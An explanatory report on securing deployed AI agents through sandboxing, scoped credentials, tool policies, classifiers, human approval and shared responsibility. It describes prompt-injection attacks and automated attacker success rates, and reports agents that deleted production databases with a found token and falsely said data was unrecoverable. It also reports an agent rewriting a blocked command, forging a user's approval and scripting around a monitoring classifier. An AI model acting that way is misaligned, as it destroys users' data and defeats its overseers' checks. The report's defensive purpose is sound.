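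Filters can also have flaws. In October, Smalley (2026) reported in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that researchers had found a way for an agent to get data past Vercel Sandbox's list of permitted destinations.

Changing what the sandbox can reach between phases of a job avoids some of the conflict between security and usefulness. In Vercel's example, the sandbox first downloads its data, then can reach only the model while the agent works, and finally can reach only the storage service that receives the results. The agent never runs while the wider access is open. However, malicious code that arrives during set-up may run then, with whatever access set-up has. Codex's cloud version makes stored secrets available only during set-up, before the agent starts, which protects them from the agent but not from a malicious package that runs during set-up.

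Someone in the deploying organisation also has to be able to enforce the settings. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) explains that since April 2026 a company's administrators have been able to set the firewall for all its repositories and stop individual repositories from adding domains. By default, each repository's administrator still controls its firewall and can turn it off. OpenAI centrally sets the policy for its staff's use of Codex, permitting expected destinations, blocking some others and requiring approval for unfamiliar domains.

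## Limiting the agent's credentials and tools

An agent that can reach only its owner's payment service can still do serious damage there if its credentials allow it. A program presents a credential, such as a password or an API key (a fixed secret string), to prove who is calling. A token is a credential that usually expires and may cover only some actions.

### An identity for the agent

Many agents log in with a person's account. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), from a non-profit that maintains login standards, calls this the most pressing security threat to agents. The foundation's members report that private equity firms run assistants under a partner's login to review merger documents, and that insurers' AI agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. The logs record the agent's actions as the person's,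 so nobody can tell afterwards which of them made a bad decision.

The Foundation wants every agent to have its own credentials, linked both to the agent's software and to the person or organisation it acts for. In the simplest case Brooker describes, the agent also inherits only some of its user's permissions. A company needs both measures, because an agent with its own identity and all of its user's permissions is easier to trace but can do just as much damage.

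Anthropic has not decided whether agents that work across several companies' systems should have their own identities or act as extensions of their users, and thinks the answer may combine the two. Treating an agent as an extension of its user is hard when the agent starts its own tasks, because there may be no user whose permissions it could inherit.

### Long-lived keys outside, short-lived tokens inside

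Long-lived credentials should stay outside the agent's environment. Claude Cowork keeps them out of its virtual machine, which gets a narrower token for each session. Anthropic can revoke that token without affecting the user's own login.

The OpenID Foundation recommends that most agents' tokens expire within minutes, but its members have seen companies store tokens that last four months. A four-month token stolen at a random point in its life has two months left on average, compared with five minutes for a ten-minute token. Short lifetimes protect much less against an agent that misuses its own token, because the agent can act immediately.

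The Foundation considers API keys outdated for agents, but when it wrote to NIST in March 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic still required them for direct access to their models. A company that wants to keep such a key away from its agent has to put a gateway between the agent and the model to add the key to each request.

Tokens should also start with few permissions. The Model Context Protocol project's security guidance recommends starting with low-risk permissions, such as reading, and requesting more when the agent first tries something that needs them. But if a server doesn't specify which permissions a task needs, the guidance calls for the client to request every permission the server lists, because a general-purpose client can't judge which ones it needs. The user or the login server is then supposed to narrow the request, so a tool provider that doesn't specify permissions makes broad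 tokens more likely.

An agent connected to many services must also keep their credentials separate. MCP forbids servers from accepting tokens issued for other services, because a thief could otherwise reuse one stolen token in several places. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) explains that the July version of the standard also requires clients to check which login server sent a response, if the response names one. This check makes it harder for a malicious login server to collect a credential meant for an honest one.

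### Rules for each tool

A token for an email service may let the agent email anyone. Narrower rules can limit which data a tool may use, who may receive that data and how much money the tool may move. *Trident* (2026), a design for policing agents' tool calls, gives the example of an office assistant at a fictional company. The assistant may email only colleagues and known vendors, share files only inside the company, and pay a vendor on file at most $5,000.

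In Trident, an administrator writes these rules before the agent is deployed, and neither the agent nor its user can change them. A language model then writes narrower rules for each task, based on the user's request. An approved call can go beyond the narrower rules but never beyond the administrator's. An employee who pastes in an attacker's prompt therefore can't authorise a payment to a stranger.

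A gateway is a good place to check such rules, provided the agent has no other way to reach outside services. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that a check's position determines which operations it can inspect and which effects it can block. A gateway can check a call to the refund tool, but not a shell command that contacts the refund service directly. Brooker's network block stops that direct connection.

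Security and compliance staff can write the rules for AWS's gateway without changing the agent's code (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). In Cedar, a rule that forbids a request overrides any rule that permits it, so a developer's more generous rule won't undo a limit set by the security team.

### The refund example

Brooker gives two rules for refunds: no refund may exceed the purchase price, and each order may have only one. His sample Cedar policy enforces neither. It lets a user named "refund-agent" process any refund under $500. The gateway would let a hijacked agent issue 1,000 refunds of $499 each, for a total of $499,000, or refund the same $20 order 1,000 times.

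In a worked example from AWS, the gateway sends Cedar the caller's identity, the tool and gateway the call uses, the order number and the amount. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, each policy's result depends only on information of this kind, so the policy can't check what the order cost or whether the shop has already refunded it. Adding an "already refunded" field to the tool call wouldn't help, because the model fills in the fields and a hijacked model could enter false values.

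AWS has since added rules that take earlier events into account. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, these rules use a record of what has happened in the session and are written in Dogwood, a language that also accepts existing Cedar policies. *Sapien* (2026), a research system with a similar aim, shows why this is useful. If a user asks an agent to "refund the person who sent me money last week", the agent needs one tool to list transactions and another to send money. A simple list of permitted tools would let it send any amount to anyone. A rule that considers earlier events can make the agent list the transactions first and then pay only a sender and an amount that appear on that list.

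A session rule could therefore refuse a second refund for the same order. But the session's record would not include refunds made by a human clerk the day before or in an earlier session, so an attacker could evade the rule by opening a new session. Rate limits, which AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* also announced for the gateway, reduce the loss without needing the order history. If the shop allowed 20 refunds a day, the most the agent could move under the $500 rule would fall to $9,980 a day, but the limit would also block legitimate refunds after the 20th.

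Only the shop's order records show every earlier refund, so the refund service has to enforce Brooker's two rules. In a single step, it should look up the order, check the price and any earlier refund, and record the new refund. If it checked first and recorded later, two simultaneous requests could both pass.

Even then the possible loss may be large. If the shop has 10,000 refundable orders worth $60 on average, one full refund per order would come to $600,000, more than the 1,000 calls at $499. Brooker is right that fixed rules let the shop calculate its maximum loss, but that loss may be more than the shop can afford. Two more rules could limit each session to the logged-in customer's orders and send refunds only to the original method of payment, so that an attacker could get back only what they had paid.

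| Rule | Information it needs | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Each refund is under $500 | The tool call | The platform's gateway |
| No order gets two refunds in one session | Earlier calls in the session | A gateway that keeps a session record |
| Each order gets one refund ever, up to its price | The shop's order records | The refund service |
| The agent refunds only the logged-in customer's orders | Who is logged in and who placed the order | The refund service, using a credential tied to the customer |

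Splitting mechanism from policy therefore works only when the platform's mechanism has the information the policy needs. The shop could copy its order history to the gateway, but the copy might be out of date, and the platform provider would hold customer data it doesn't otherwise need. Enforcing the last two rules in the refund service is simpler. The gateway still rejects oversized refunds and keeps the agent from reaching the service any other way.

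Some rules are too vague to enforce deterministically. Sapien uses AI judges where its policy language can't express a limit exactly, which it describes as a best-effort measure. Checking an amount of money rarely requires a judge, so payment limits are among the easiest to make deterministic.

### When one agent hands work to another

An agent that gives part of its job to another agent, often called a sub-agent, also has to give it some access. It is safest to give the sub-agent only the access its part of the job needs. If the shop's support agent asks a sub-agent to find a parcel, the sub-agent needs a token that lets it read one order's delivery status. With the support agent's token, it could also issue refunds.

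The OpenID Foundation recommends reducing permissions at every handover and keeping a record of who made the original request. In its example, a request passes from a person to a personal assistant, then to a specialised agent and finally to an outside company's agent. The last service may see only that "Agent D" is asking, and so be unable to tell whether a person wanted the action. Existing token formats don't represent such a chain cleanly. AWS says its platform keeps a record that links the agent's actions to the user, but if the chain crosses several companies, they must all pass the record on.

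Permissions can also combine across agents. If one agent can read email and another can make payments, an attacker who can impersonate both can read email and make payments.

Anthropic notes that a sub-agent can protect the main agent by reading untrusted text and returning only structured facts. But if the main agent trusts those facts more than an ordinary tool's output because they came from within the same system, an attacker has a new way in. Suppose the parcel sub-agent reads a delivery page with hidden instructions and replies, "The parcel is lost and the manager has approved a refund." The support agent might believe this because it came from its own sub-agent.

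The developer could limit the sub-agent's reply to a date and one of four delivery statuses. The attacker could then no longer invent a manager's approval, but could still make the sub-agent report "lost", which might lead to a refund, so the limits in the refund service would still be necessary.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a database of business contacts belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who was using it to build a web application. He had ordered a code freeze, so nothing should have changed. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes a *Fast Company* article reporting that Lemkin had built the application entirely on Replit, with its database and agent. One company therefore controlled almost every layer at which someone could have blocked the deletion.

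The agent wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. *Fortune* (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data himself, while *Fast Company* credited Replit. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. He said the company had begun automatically separating development databases, used for trying out changes, from production databases, which hold live data. He also announced better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. NDTV reported that he promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation.

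Separating the development and production databases is the strongest of these changes if the agent's credentials give it access only to the development database. A planning mode protects the data only while the user keeps it on.

In the second case, on 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It ran into a credential problem, found a token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, in nine seconds.

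Crane quotes the agent's statement that it had guessed and broken its instructions. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of why it acted. The rule the agent cited concerned destructive commands in Git, the version-control program, but the agent made this deletion through a request to Railway. Both points support Crane's conclusion that written instructions can't be the only protection.

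PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains. Crane says nothing warned him that it could also delete volumes, and that Railway gave customers no way to limit its tokens. But Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers could limit a token to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, though he accepts that the process didn't make the right choice obvious.

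These options limit where a token works but, as Abdelwahab describes them, not which operations it can perform there. So a token limited to the production environment might still have been able to delete the production database. Crane asks for tokens that can also be limited by operation, and a token that could only change domains would have prevented this deletion. Railway also offers tokens with more detailed permissions, but it designed them for outside applications that act for a user.

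Crane and Abdelwahab also described the backups differently. Crane cited Railway's documentation, according to which wiping a volume deletes its backups, and PocketOS at first had to restore a three-month-old copy. Abdelwahab says that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable. Railway recovered the data, apparently in full according to Tom's Hardware, and Crane confirmed the recovery on 27 April.

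Railway then changed its API to give users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, as its website already did. Deletions through the API had previously taken effect immediately. Railway also now delays the deletion of backups, and it said it would review how customers choose a token's permissions.

The delay would have helped Crane, who contacted Railway within ten minutes, but it would not help a company whose agent deleted a database on Friday afternoon if nobody noticed until Monday. A delay works only if the token used to request the deletion can't also be used to cancel the delay.

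### What tool and hosting providers can do

Both cases support giving part of the work of containing agents to the companies whose services they call. A hosting company can offer tokens limited to specific operations, delay deletions, and keep backups that a customer's everyday token can't erase. Customers can't add these protections to the company's API, and each protection helps every customer, whichever agent they use. The customer still has to choose the narrow token and keep broader ones out of files the agent can read.

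Crane also wants confirmation steps that an agent can't complete by itself, such as approval by text message. These would interrupt the automated scripts that Railway says have long relied on its API. Delaying deletion would interrupt them less, because the scripts could continue while the data remains recoverable.

Safeguards on one route don't help if the agent can take another route without them. Railway already had safeguards on its website and had built an MCP server with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. The agent bypassed both by sending a request straight to the older API, which accepted the token the agent had found.

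Madden (2026), writing for the database software company Prisma in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, calls such deletions "tool failures". The latest version of Prisma's software no longer includes the command that resets a database. This makes an accidental deletion less likely, but an agent whose database login permits deletion can still delete the database without using that software. The deploying organisation also has to remove that permission from the login.

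### Connectors and the tools behind them

Companies increasingly connect agents to tools through MCP. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of its software kits, which developers use to build on MCP. An MCP server, the program that offers the tools, can label each tool, for example as read-only or destructive. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, these labels are only hints, because a server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. Clients must not trust labels from an untrusted server.

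Even accurate labels would not be enough, because the label on an email search tool can't show whether the same session also has a tool for sending data out. The blog suggests that a policy engine could use labels to block outside communication once a session has read private data, but that any guarantee should come from sandboxes and network controls.

A directory of reviewed connectors saves each customer from inspecting every tool. Anthropic advises people to treat anything outside its own directory as untrusted and to test it on fake data first. But not every directory screens its entries well. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports that the company got a malicious test entry into nine of the 11 MCP registries it tried.

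Reviewing a tool before listing it can't catch later changes. The OpenID Foundation describes a server that offers a "random fact of the day", behaves harmlessly at first, and later steals data or manipulates other tools. The foundation says the security firm Invariant Labs has used such attacks in demonstrations to take login keys from Claude Desktop and Cursor. The Model Context Protocol project's security group is still discussing whether a change after approval should count as a new version, require fresh approval or be treated as a security event.

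One remedy is to store a fingerprint of what the user approved and ask again if the approved item changes. This works for a local settings file or a tool's description, but it can't detect when a remote server keeps the same description and changes what it does with the data. A company therefore also needs to limit the token it gives that server.

### The dispute over launching local servers

In April 2026, OX Security criticized how MCP's software development kits start servers on a user's machine. The client runs a command from its settings, and the kit doesn't check that the command starts an MCP server. An attacker who can change the command can therefore run their own program. OX ran commands on six live platforms this way, and its work led to at least ten entries in the public register of software flaws.

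In the coding editor Windsurf, the attack needed no action from the user. TechTalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes how the AI proposed a dangerous change to the settings file, and the editor applied it and ran the command immediately.

OX wanted the official kits to allow only approved commands, or only commands declared in advance in a manifest, and argued that one change would protect every product built on them. Anthropic, which created MCP, called the behaviour "expected" and declined to make the change. OX says Anthropic described the design as a secure default and left developers responsible for checking what goes into the command. LangChain and Microsoft, whose products OX also examined, likewise said the behaviour was by design. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic donated MCP to a foundation under the Linux Foundation in December 2025, so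 the question now concerns more than one company.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project's security policy says that a malicious local server can run any code once the user starts it. The part of the development kit that launches servers "is not a sandbox", and anyone who runs a server with reduced privileges has to enforce the isolation themselves. *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”* (Hirschberg, 2026), from the rival security company ARMO, accepts OX's technical findings but objects to singling out MCP. Git, the package manager npm and the data-science program Jupyter also run commands from files, and some common tools do so without the approval that MCP clients usually require.

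Hirschberg concedes that agents make the old pattern more dangerous. Those tools assumed that a person would review a file before the computer ran it, but a hijacked agent can write the file itself. He suggests that a program ask for approval again whenever its settings change. This would address the Windsurf attack if the agent couldn't give the approval.

Developers have to fix part of this themselves, because only they know which servers their product should start and whether a stranger's text can reach the command. But so many products made the same mistake that a warning in the documentation is probably not enough. The kits' makers could restrict launching by default and let developers remove the restriction. An approved list of commands would be a weak restriction. One of OX's attacks got past such a list by using npx, which runs whatever package it is given. A manifest that also fixed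 the package and its version would be stronger but less convenient.

For now, the project's guidance makes the developers of MCP clients responsible. A client that offers one-click installation of local servers must show the full command and get the user's approval. The guidance recommends running the server in a sandbox but doesn't require it. Many users can't judge a shell command, so the sandbox matters more than the approval. OX also recommends sandboxing these servers, and a company can do it without waiting for OX and the MCP project to agree on who should change the code.

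## Using guardrails and human approval

Even with narrow credentials, the shop's support agent can do things that are permitted but wrong, such as refunding an order because a customer lied about it. A rule about amounts or accounts won't catch that, so a model or a person has to judge the action itself. The model provider can train the model to ignore injected instructions. A classifier, usually a second and smaller model, can check what the agent reads or what it is about to do. The harness can also stop and ask a person. How often each of these safeguards fails depends heavily on the attacker.

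### How well trained models resist

Only the model provider can do the training. A developer's only control over it is the choice of model, so the published robustness figures are mainly useful for making that choice.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) reports a test in which the security firm Gray Swan ran 1,804 attacks against the model in 37 scenarios. Gray Swan chose the attacks from public hacking competitions because they had worked on many different models. Attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15. With 15 attempts, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others.

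Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 in November. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives Sol's failure rate as about 0.05% when the attack came through the user's prompt and 3.77% when it was hidden in something the agent read, which is the more relevant figure for an agent that reads strangers' emails.

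Attackers can automate their attempts, so even a 0.1% success rate can compromise many agents. If somebody sends a malicious email to each of a million inboxes, and a different agent reads each inbox, about 1,000 agents would be hijacked.

That calculation treats every attempt as an independent draw, but the 0.1% is an average over many different attacks, most of which fail nearly every time while a few succeed much more often. An attacker who sends a million copies of one email might hijack no agents, or far more than 1,000 if the email is one of the few that work. Gray Swan chose strong attacks, though, so an ordinary attacker's first attempt would probably do worse than the average.

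### What a better attacker does to the figures

A fixed set of attacks tests a model against methods that people already know. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which Hayum and colleagues cited to NIST, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences. They used automated search and human testers to revise each attack according to how the defence responded. Anthropic cites the study as a reason not to rely on fixed benchmarks.

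Anthropic's own later tests support the same conclusion. Gray Swan makes an automated attacker called Shade, which improves by practising against a model. In one test, Shade attacked coding agents in 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan then made a stronger version by training it for longer on more varied attacks, and ran it on the same scenarios. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when each model reasoned before acting. "Probes" are classifiers that inspect tool results before the model acts on them.

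| Model | Earlier attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, with probes | Scenarios breached at least once, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% | 39 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% | 35 of 40 |

Opus 5 went from 2.7% to 90.9% without any change to the model. The 2.7% figure alone would have made it seem nearly safe for coding work.

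Anthropic rightly calls this test highly permissive. Shade had trained on the same scenarios it attacked, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up and risks detection with each attempt. The 57% therefore doesn't predict what will happen to a company's coding agent. But an attacker who studies a popular open-source agent on their own computer can practise undetected as often as they like.

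The Fable 5.1 figures also include answers from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which takes over when a classifier flags a request as possible hacking. In the stronger test, this happened to about 64% of requests, and every successful attack came through Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself and never followed the injected instructions. That is encouraging, although the requests the classifier left for it may have been easier to resist. A safeguard against people using the model to hack had sent many requests to a model that was easier to hijack. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. On Gray Swan's fixed benchmark, the fallback to Opus 4.8 made no real difference.

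A result of zero successful attacks needs the same caution. VentureBeat reported in February that Opus 4.6 had resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, as did 78.6% of attackers given 200 attempts. By September, coding had become the weak point, while Shade succeeded in only two of 2,800 attempts on Fable 5.1 in computer-use tasks. The tests may differ in other ways, but resistance on one kind of task doesn't carry over to another.

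Benchmarks also get harder. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a 2.0% success rate for attackers given 15 attempts against Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. The September system card puts the rate at 4.8%, after Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks.

Training is still worthwhile. According to The Decoder, in late 2025 a single strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, and attackers given 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time. Against the later Opus 4.7, attackers given 100 attempts succeeded 5–6% of the time, though the benchmark may not have been the same. Better training stops casual attackers and makes serious ones work harder, but it can't give the shop a number to use in its worst-case estimate.

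### Classifiers on what the agent reads and does

An input classifier checks each web page, email or tool result before it reaches the model and flags text that looks like an injected instruction. Anthropic notes that the classifier can be a small, fast model because it doesn't have to do the agent's reasoning. It must also check the output of trusted tools, because a GitHub connector that has passed every malware check can still return a README containing malicious instructions written by a stranger.

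The probes in the table are input classifiers. They cut the stronger attacker's per-attempt success rate against Opus 5 from 91% to 18%, but Shade still breached all 40 scenarios at least once. Probes are worth having against an attacker who gets one or two attempts before somebody notices, but they help much less against one who can keep trying. It is therefore useful to count flagged attempts and suspend the agent after a few.

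An action classifier checks a tool call before the agent makes it. Claude Code's auto mode, now its default, combines an action classifier with the input probes. Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat both independently. The classifier and the probes do check different things, but an attacker who can test attacks on the whole product can search for text that gets past both at once.

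In Anthropic's browser tests, auto mode stopped every attack on Fable 5.1 across 110 scenarios with ten attempts each. Even if all 1,100 attempts were independent, the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 0.27%. The attacks were also less demanding than Shade's, because testers had written them against Opus 4.7 and reused them.

Action classifiers can also catch harm that no attacker caused. Auto mode stops about 83% of what Anthropic calls overeager behaviour, where the agent goes beyond what the user wanted in order to finish the job. It also blocks 0.4% of harmless commands. Because overeager commands are rare, even that low rate can make most blocks false alarms. Suppose an agent runs 10,000 commands, of which 20 are overeager. Auto mode would block about 17 of those 20 and miss three, but it would also block about 40 harmless commands. A stricter setting would produce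 more false alarms.

Training reduces the overeager actions themselves. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model is much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to step outside its limits. But in tests without extra safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic compared it with.

### Asking a person

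Claude Code users soon began to tire of permission requests, and Anthropic found from usage data that they approved about 93% of them.

The 93% approval rate doesn't by itself show that people were careless, because a perfect reviewer would also have approved 93% of the requests if that many were fine. It also can't be compared with auto mode's 83%, because an approval rate doesn't measure how many of the bad requests people caught. The change in users' habits is better evidence of fatigue. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often while it was working. They had moved from checking every step to watching for signs of trouble.

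Watching works if the user can recognise trouble. Anthropic expects this to get harder as agents write more complicated commands and people run several agents at once. For users who don't program, it may never have been realistic. Consider this command, which Anthropic uses as an example:

`find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`

The command deletes every file whose name ends in ".tmp", in the current folder and all the folders inside it. A programmer can see that and may know whether the files matter, but an accountant who sees the command in a pop-up window can only guess. VentureBeat reports a similar objection from Willison, who thinks it's unfair to ask people who aren't programmers to spot a prompt injection.

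The accountant could judge a different request: "Delete 214 temporary files from the Invoices folder? You can restore them for 30 days." This gives the effect, the number of files and whether the user can undo it. Ordinary code has to produce that sentence from the actual command and folder. If the agent writes the description, a hijacked agent can describe a harmful action as a harmless one.

Approval requests also have to be rare enough for people to take them seriously. If each of the shop's 400 daily conversations led to one request, and each request took 30 seconds to judge, a reviewer would spend more than three hours a day on them and would soon stop reading. If the shop asked only about refunds over $100, and there were 12 of those a day, reviewing them would take six minutes. The refund service's fixed rules could handle smaller refunds.

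Approval should come from someone who knows enough to judge the action. A customer can confirm a new delivery address but shouldn't approve their own refund. A clerk who can see the order and the conversation can better judge whether the refund is deserved. Neither person's approval would help much in a case like Anthropic's phishing exercise, where the attacker had already fooled the user.

For work such as coding, reviewing the finished changes once, before they leave the sandbox, is often better than interrupting someone 50 times for approval. An email or a payment leaves the sandbox as soon as the agent sends it, so a person has to approve it beforehand.

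Application developers decide most of how human approval works, because they choose which actions need approval and what the request contains. A platform can provide a way to pause a tool call and keep a reliable record of who approved it. The deploying organisation has to provide people who have enough time to review the requests.

### Separating the plan from the data

Language models have no division between commands and data. Databases once had a version of this problem. When a website pasted a visitor's text into a database command, an attacker could type text that became a command of its own. Prepared statements largely fixed this by settling the command first and treating whatever the visitor typed as data.

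CaMeL builds the division around the model. Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, describe it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Take the agent that accepts a meeting invitation from Bob. Fixing its steps in advance did not prevent hidden text in Bob's email from changing the address on the reply. CaMeL would handle the task like this:

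1. A planning model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program that finds Bob's latest email, takes the reply address from it and sends an acceptance.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address.
3. The interpreter that runs the program labels this address as coming from the email, and the label follows the address wherever the program uses it.
4. Before the message goes out, the interpreter checks a policy. The policy might allow only recipients whom the user named or who are in the user's contacts.

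If the attacker has inserted their own address, the check fails, and the interpreter can refuse the call or ask the user. The hidden text may have completely misled the second model, but that model had no tools to misuse, and the planning model never received the text.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks that contain injection attacks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in place (67% in an early version of the paper), while an undefended agent completed 84%. CaMeL therefore completed about one-twelfth fewer tasks than the undefended agent. Its guarantee follows from the design rather than from a count of failed attacks, so a cleverer attacker does not erode it as Shade eroded Opus 5's resistance.

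It covers only what the policies cover, though, and hidden instructions can still make the second model write a false summary of Bob's email.

CaMeL suits tasks whose steps the planner can work out beforehand. A request such as "do what Bob asks in his email" gives it almost nothing to plan with, and a coding agent often can't know its next step until it reads the last error message. This probably explains much of the slow adoption. CaMeL remains mainly a research design, and Anthropic, for example, describes classifiers, approvals and sandboxes as the safeguards for its agents. CaMeL's influence is easier to see in other research, such as ceLLMate, whose model also selects the policies before reading anything from the web.

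A developer can apply the principle without using the interpreter. For example, the shop takes the customer's identity from the login and never from the conversation.

### Platform guardrails and the application's own

Cloud companies sell classifiers as a service. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Google's Model Armor can all check text for signs of prompt injection. Agent products have their own classifiers built in, such as auto mode in Claude Code and Auto-Review in OpenAI's Codex.

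A platform provider is much better placed than a small developer to train such a classifier, because it can pay professional attackers and learn from attempted attacks on many customers. A small developer that wrote its own injection detector would have to compete with Shade without those resources.

A general classifier may recognise a hidden instruction, but a polite, fluent request for another customer's address doesn't contain one. A shop can catch such a request with a few lines of code that check whether every order number in the agent's reply belongs to the logged-in customer.

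General classifiers also raise false alarms in specialised work. An agent that sorts suspected phishing emails for a security team routinely reads malicious instructions, and a standard setting might block much of its work. The team needs to be able to adjust the threshold for that one input without turning the classifier off everywhere.

Developers should also find out what a platform's guardrail does when it flags a request. It may block the request, warn the user or, as with Fable 5.1, send the request to another model. In Gray Swan's fixed benchmark, roughly half of Fable 5.1's coding runs fell back to Opus 4.8, so a developer who chose Fable 5.1 for its robustness would often have been getting the older model.

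### Where a guardrail should sit

A check in the harness is usually weaker than one in the system that carries out the action. The harness checks the text of a command, and many different commands can have the same effect. A file system that blocks all deletions does so however the command is written.

Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1 and found examples of the agent getting around guardrails and approval requirements. When a faulty security check blocked all of its version-control commands, the agent rewrote a routine command in a form the check would not recognise. In another case, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the agent supplied a made-up quotation from the user. An almost finished version of the model wrote a script during an outage of auto mode's classifier to get round future outages, and saved it for later use.

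In these cases the agent was trying to finish what somebody had asked for, with no attacker involved. Auto mode blocked some of the attempts, including the rewritten command. Anthropic found such behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored, which could still mean up to 100 in a million. Training can reduce the tendency, as it apparently has at OpenAI. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around Auto-Review, compared with a rate of 5% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

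Checks in the environment can also fail. An outside tester found that Fable 5.1 had used a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the issue low in severity. The agent had to find a flaw to get past the sandbox, whereas forging the approval took only a sentence of text.

The harness has one advantage in that it has access to the user's request. A file system can't distinguish a deletion the user wanted from one the agent decided on itself. So it makes sense for the harness to handle judgements about intent, and for the environment or the service behind the tool to block anything that must never happen.

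Human approval needs both the harness and the service that carries out the action. For a refund over $100, the harness can gather the order and the conversation for a clerk to read. The clerk's answer should then go straight to the refund service, through a login the agent can't use, and should apply only to that order and amount. If the approval comes back through the agent instead, the service can't verify that a person gave it.

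## Writing down who is responsible

The shop's support agent now depends on checks that several companies run, and each check works only while somebody maintains it. Most attempts to write down who maintains what start from a scheme that cloud companies already use.

### The cloud model, and why agents strain it

Cloud companies call their division of security work with customers shared responsibility. The provider secures the buildings, the hardware and the software that keeps customers apart, and the customer secures whatever it puts there. The dividing line depends on the service. A company that rents a bare virtual machine has to update the operating system and configure the firewall itself. A company that rents finished software, such as webmail, mostly decides who gets an account and what data goes in.

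The division of responsibility can determine who pays for a breach. In 2019 an intruder exploited a misconfigured firewall at the US bank Capital One, which ran on AWS, to get the firewall's credentials. Those credentials gave access to far more data than a firewall needs, and the intruder copied data on about 106 million people. Capital One was responsible for both the misconfiguration and the excessive access, and a bank regulator fined it $80 million. Later in 2019 AWS released a safer version of the service that had supplied the credentials, a change only AWS could make.

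Agents involve more companies, and none of them fully controls what the agent does. One company trains the model, another runs the loop, a third writes the prompt, and a stranger may have written the email the agent is reading. Some of the tools also belong to outsiders. For example, the parcel carrier whose tracking service the shop's agent calls may have no contract with the platform provider.

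CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong* says that earlier responsibility models also overlooked who supplies the underlying AI model. Microsoft has published an AI version of its cloud responsibility scheme, but CoSAI noted in May 2026 that AWS had not done the same.

### One accountable party per component

CoSAI's framework divides an AI system into five layers and recommends exactly one accountable party for each component. It uses a common management scheme in which the "responsible" party does the work and the "accountable" party answers for the result. The table lists the parties that the framework names as accountable where it describes the evidence each layer should produce.

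| Layer | What it covers | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Policies, regulation and staff training | The deploying organisation |
| Information | Data and who may use it | The deploying organisation and the model provider |
| Application | The product, its tools and its safety checks | The application developer and the agent platform |
| Platform | Hosting and running the model | The cloud provider and the model provider |
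| Model | Training and known weaknesses | The model provider |

Three of the five layers have two parties, so the rule has to apply to parts of a layer. This can be hard for tool calls. The framework gives the supplier of the agent platform "primary responsibility" for safety controls around running tools, and the application developer a supporting role. Another of its tables makes the developer accountable for plugins, data connections and application safety systems, with the agent platform in support.

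If the shop's agent issues a refund it shouldn't, each company can cite the passage that favours it. The two passages are consistent if the platform is responsible for whether the check on tool calls works and the developer is responsible for whether the rule is right. A contract should state this division of responsibility.

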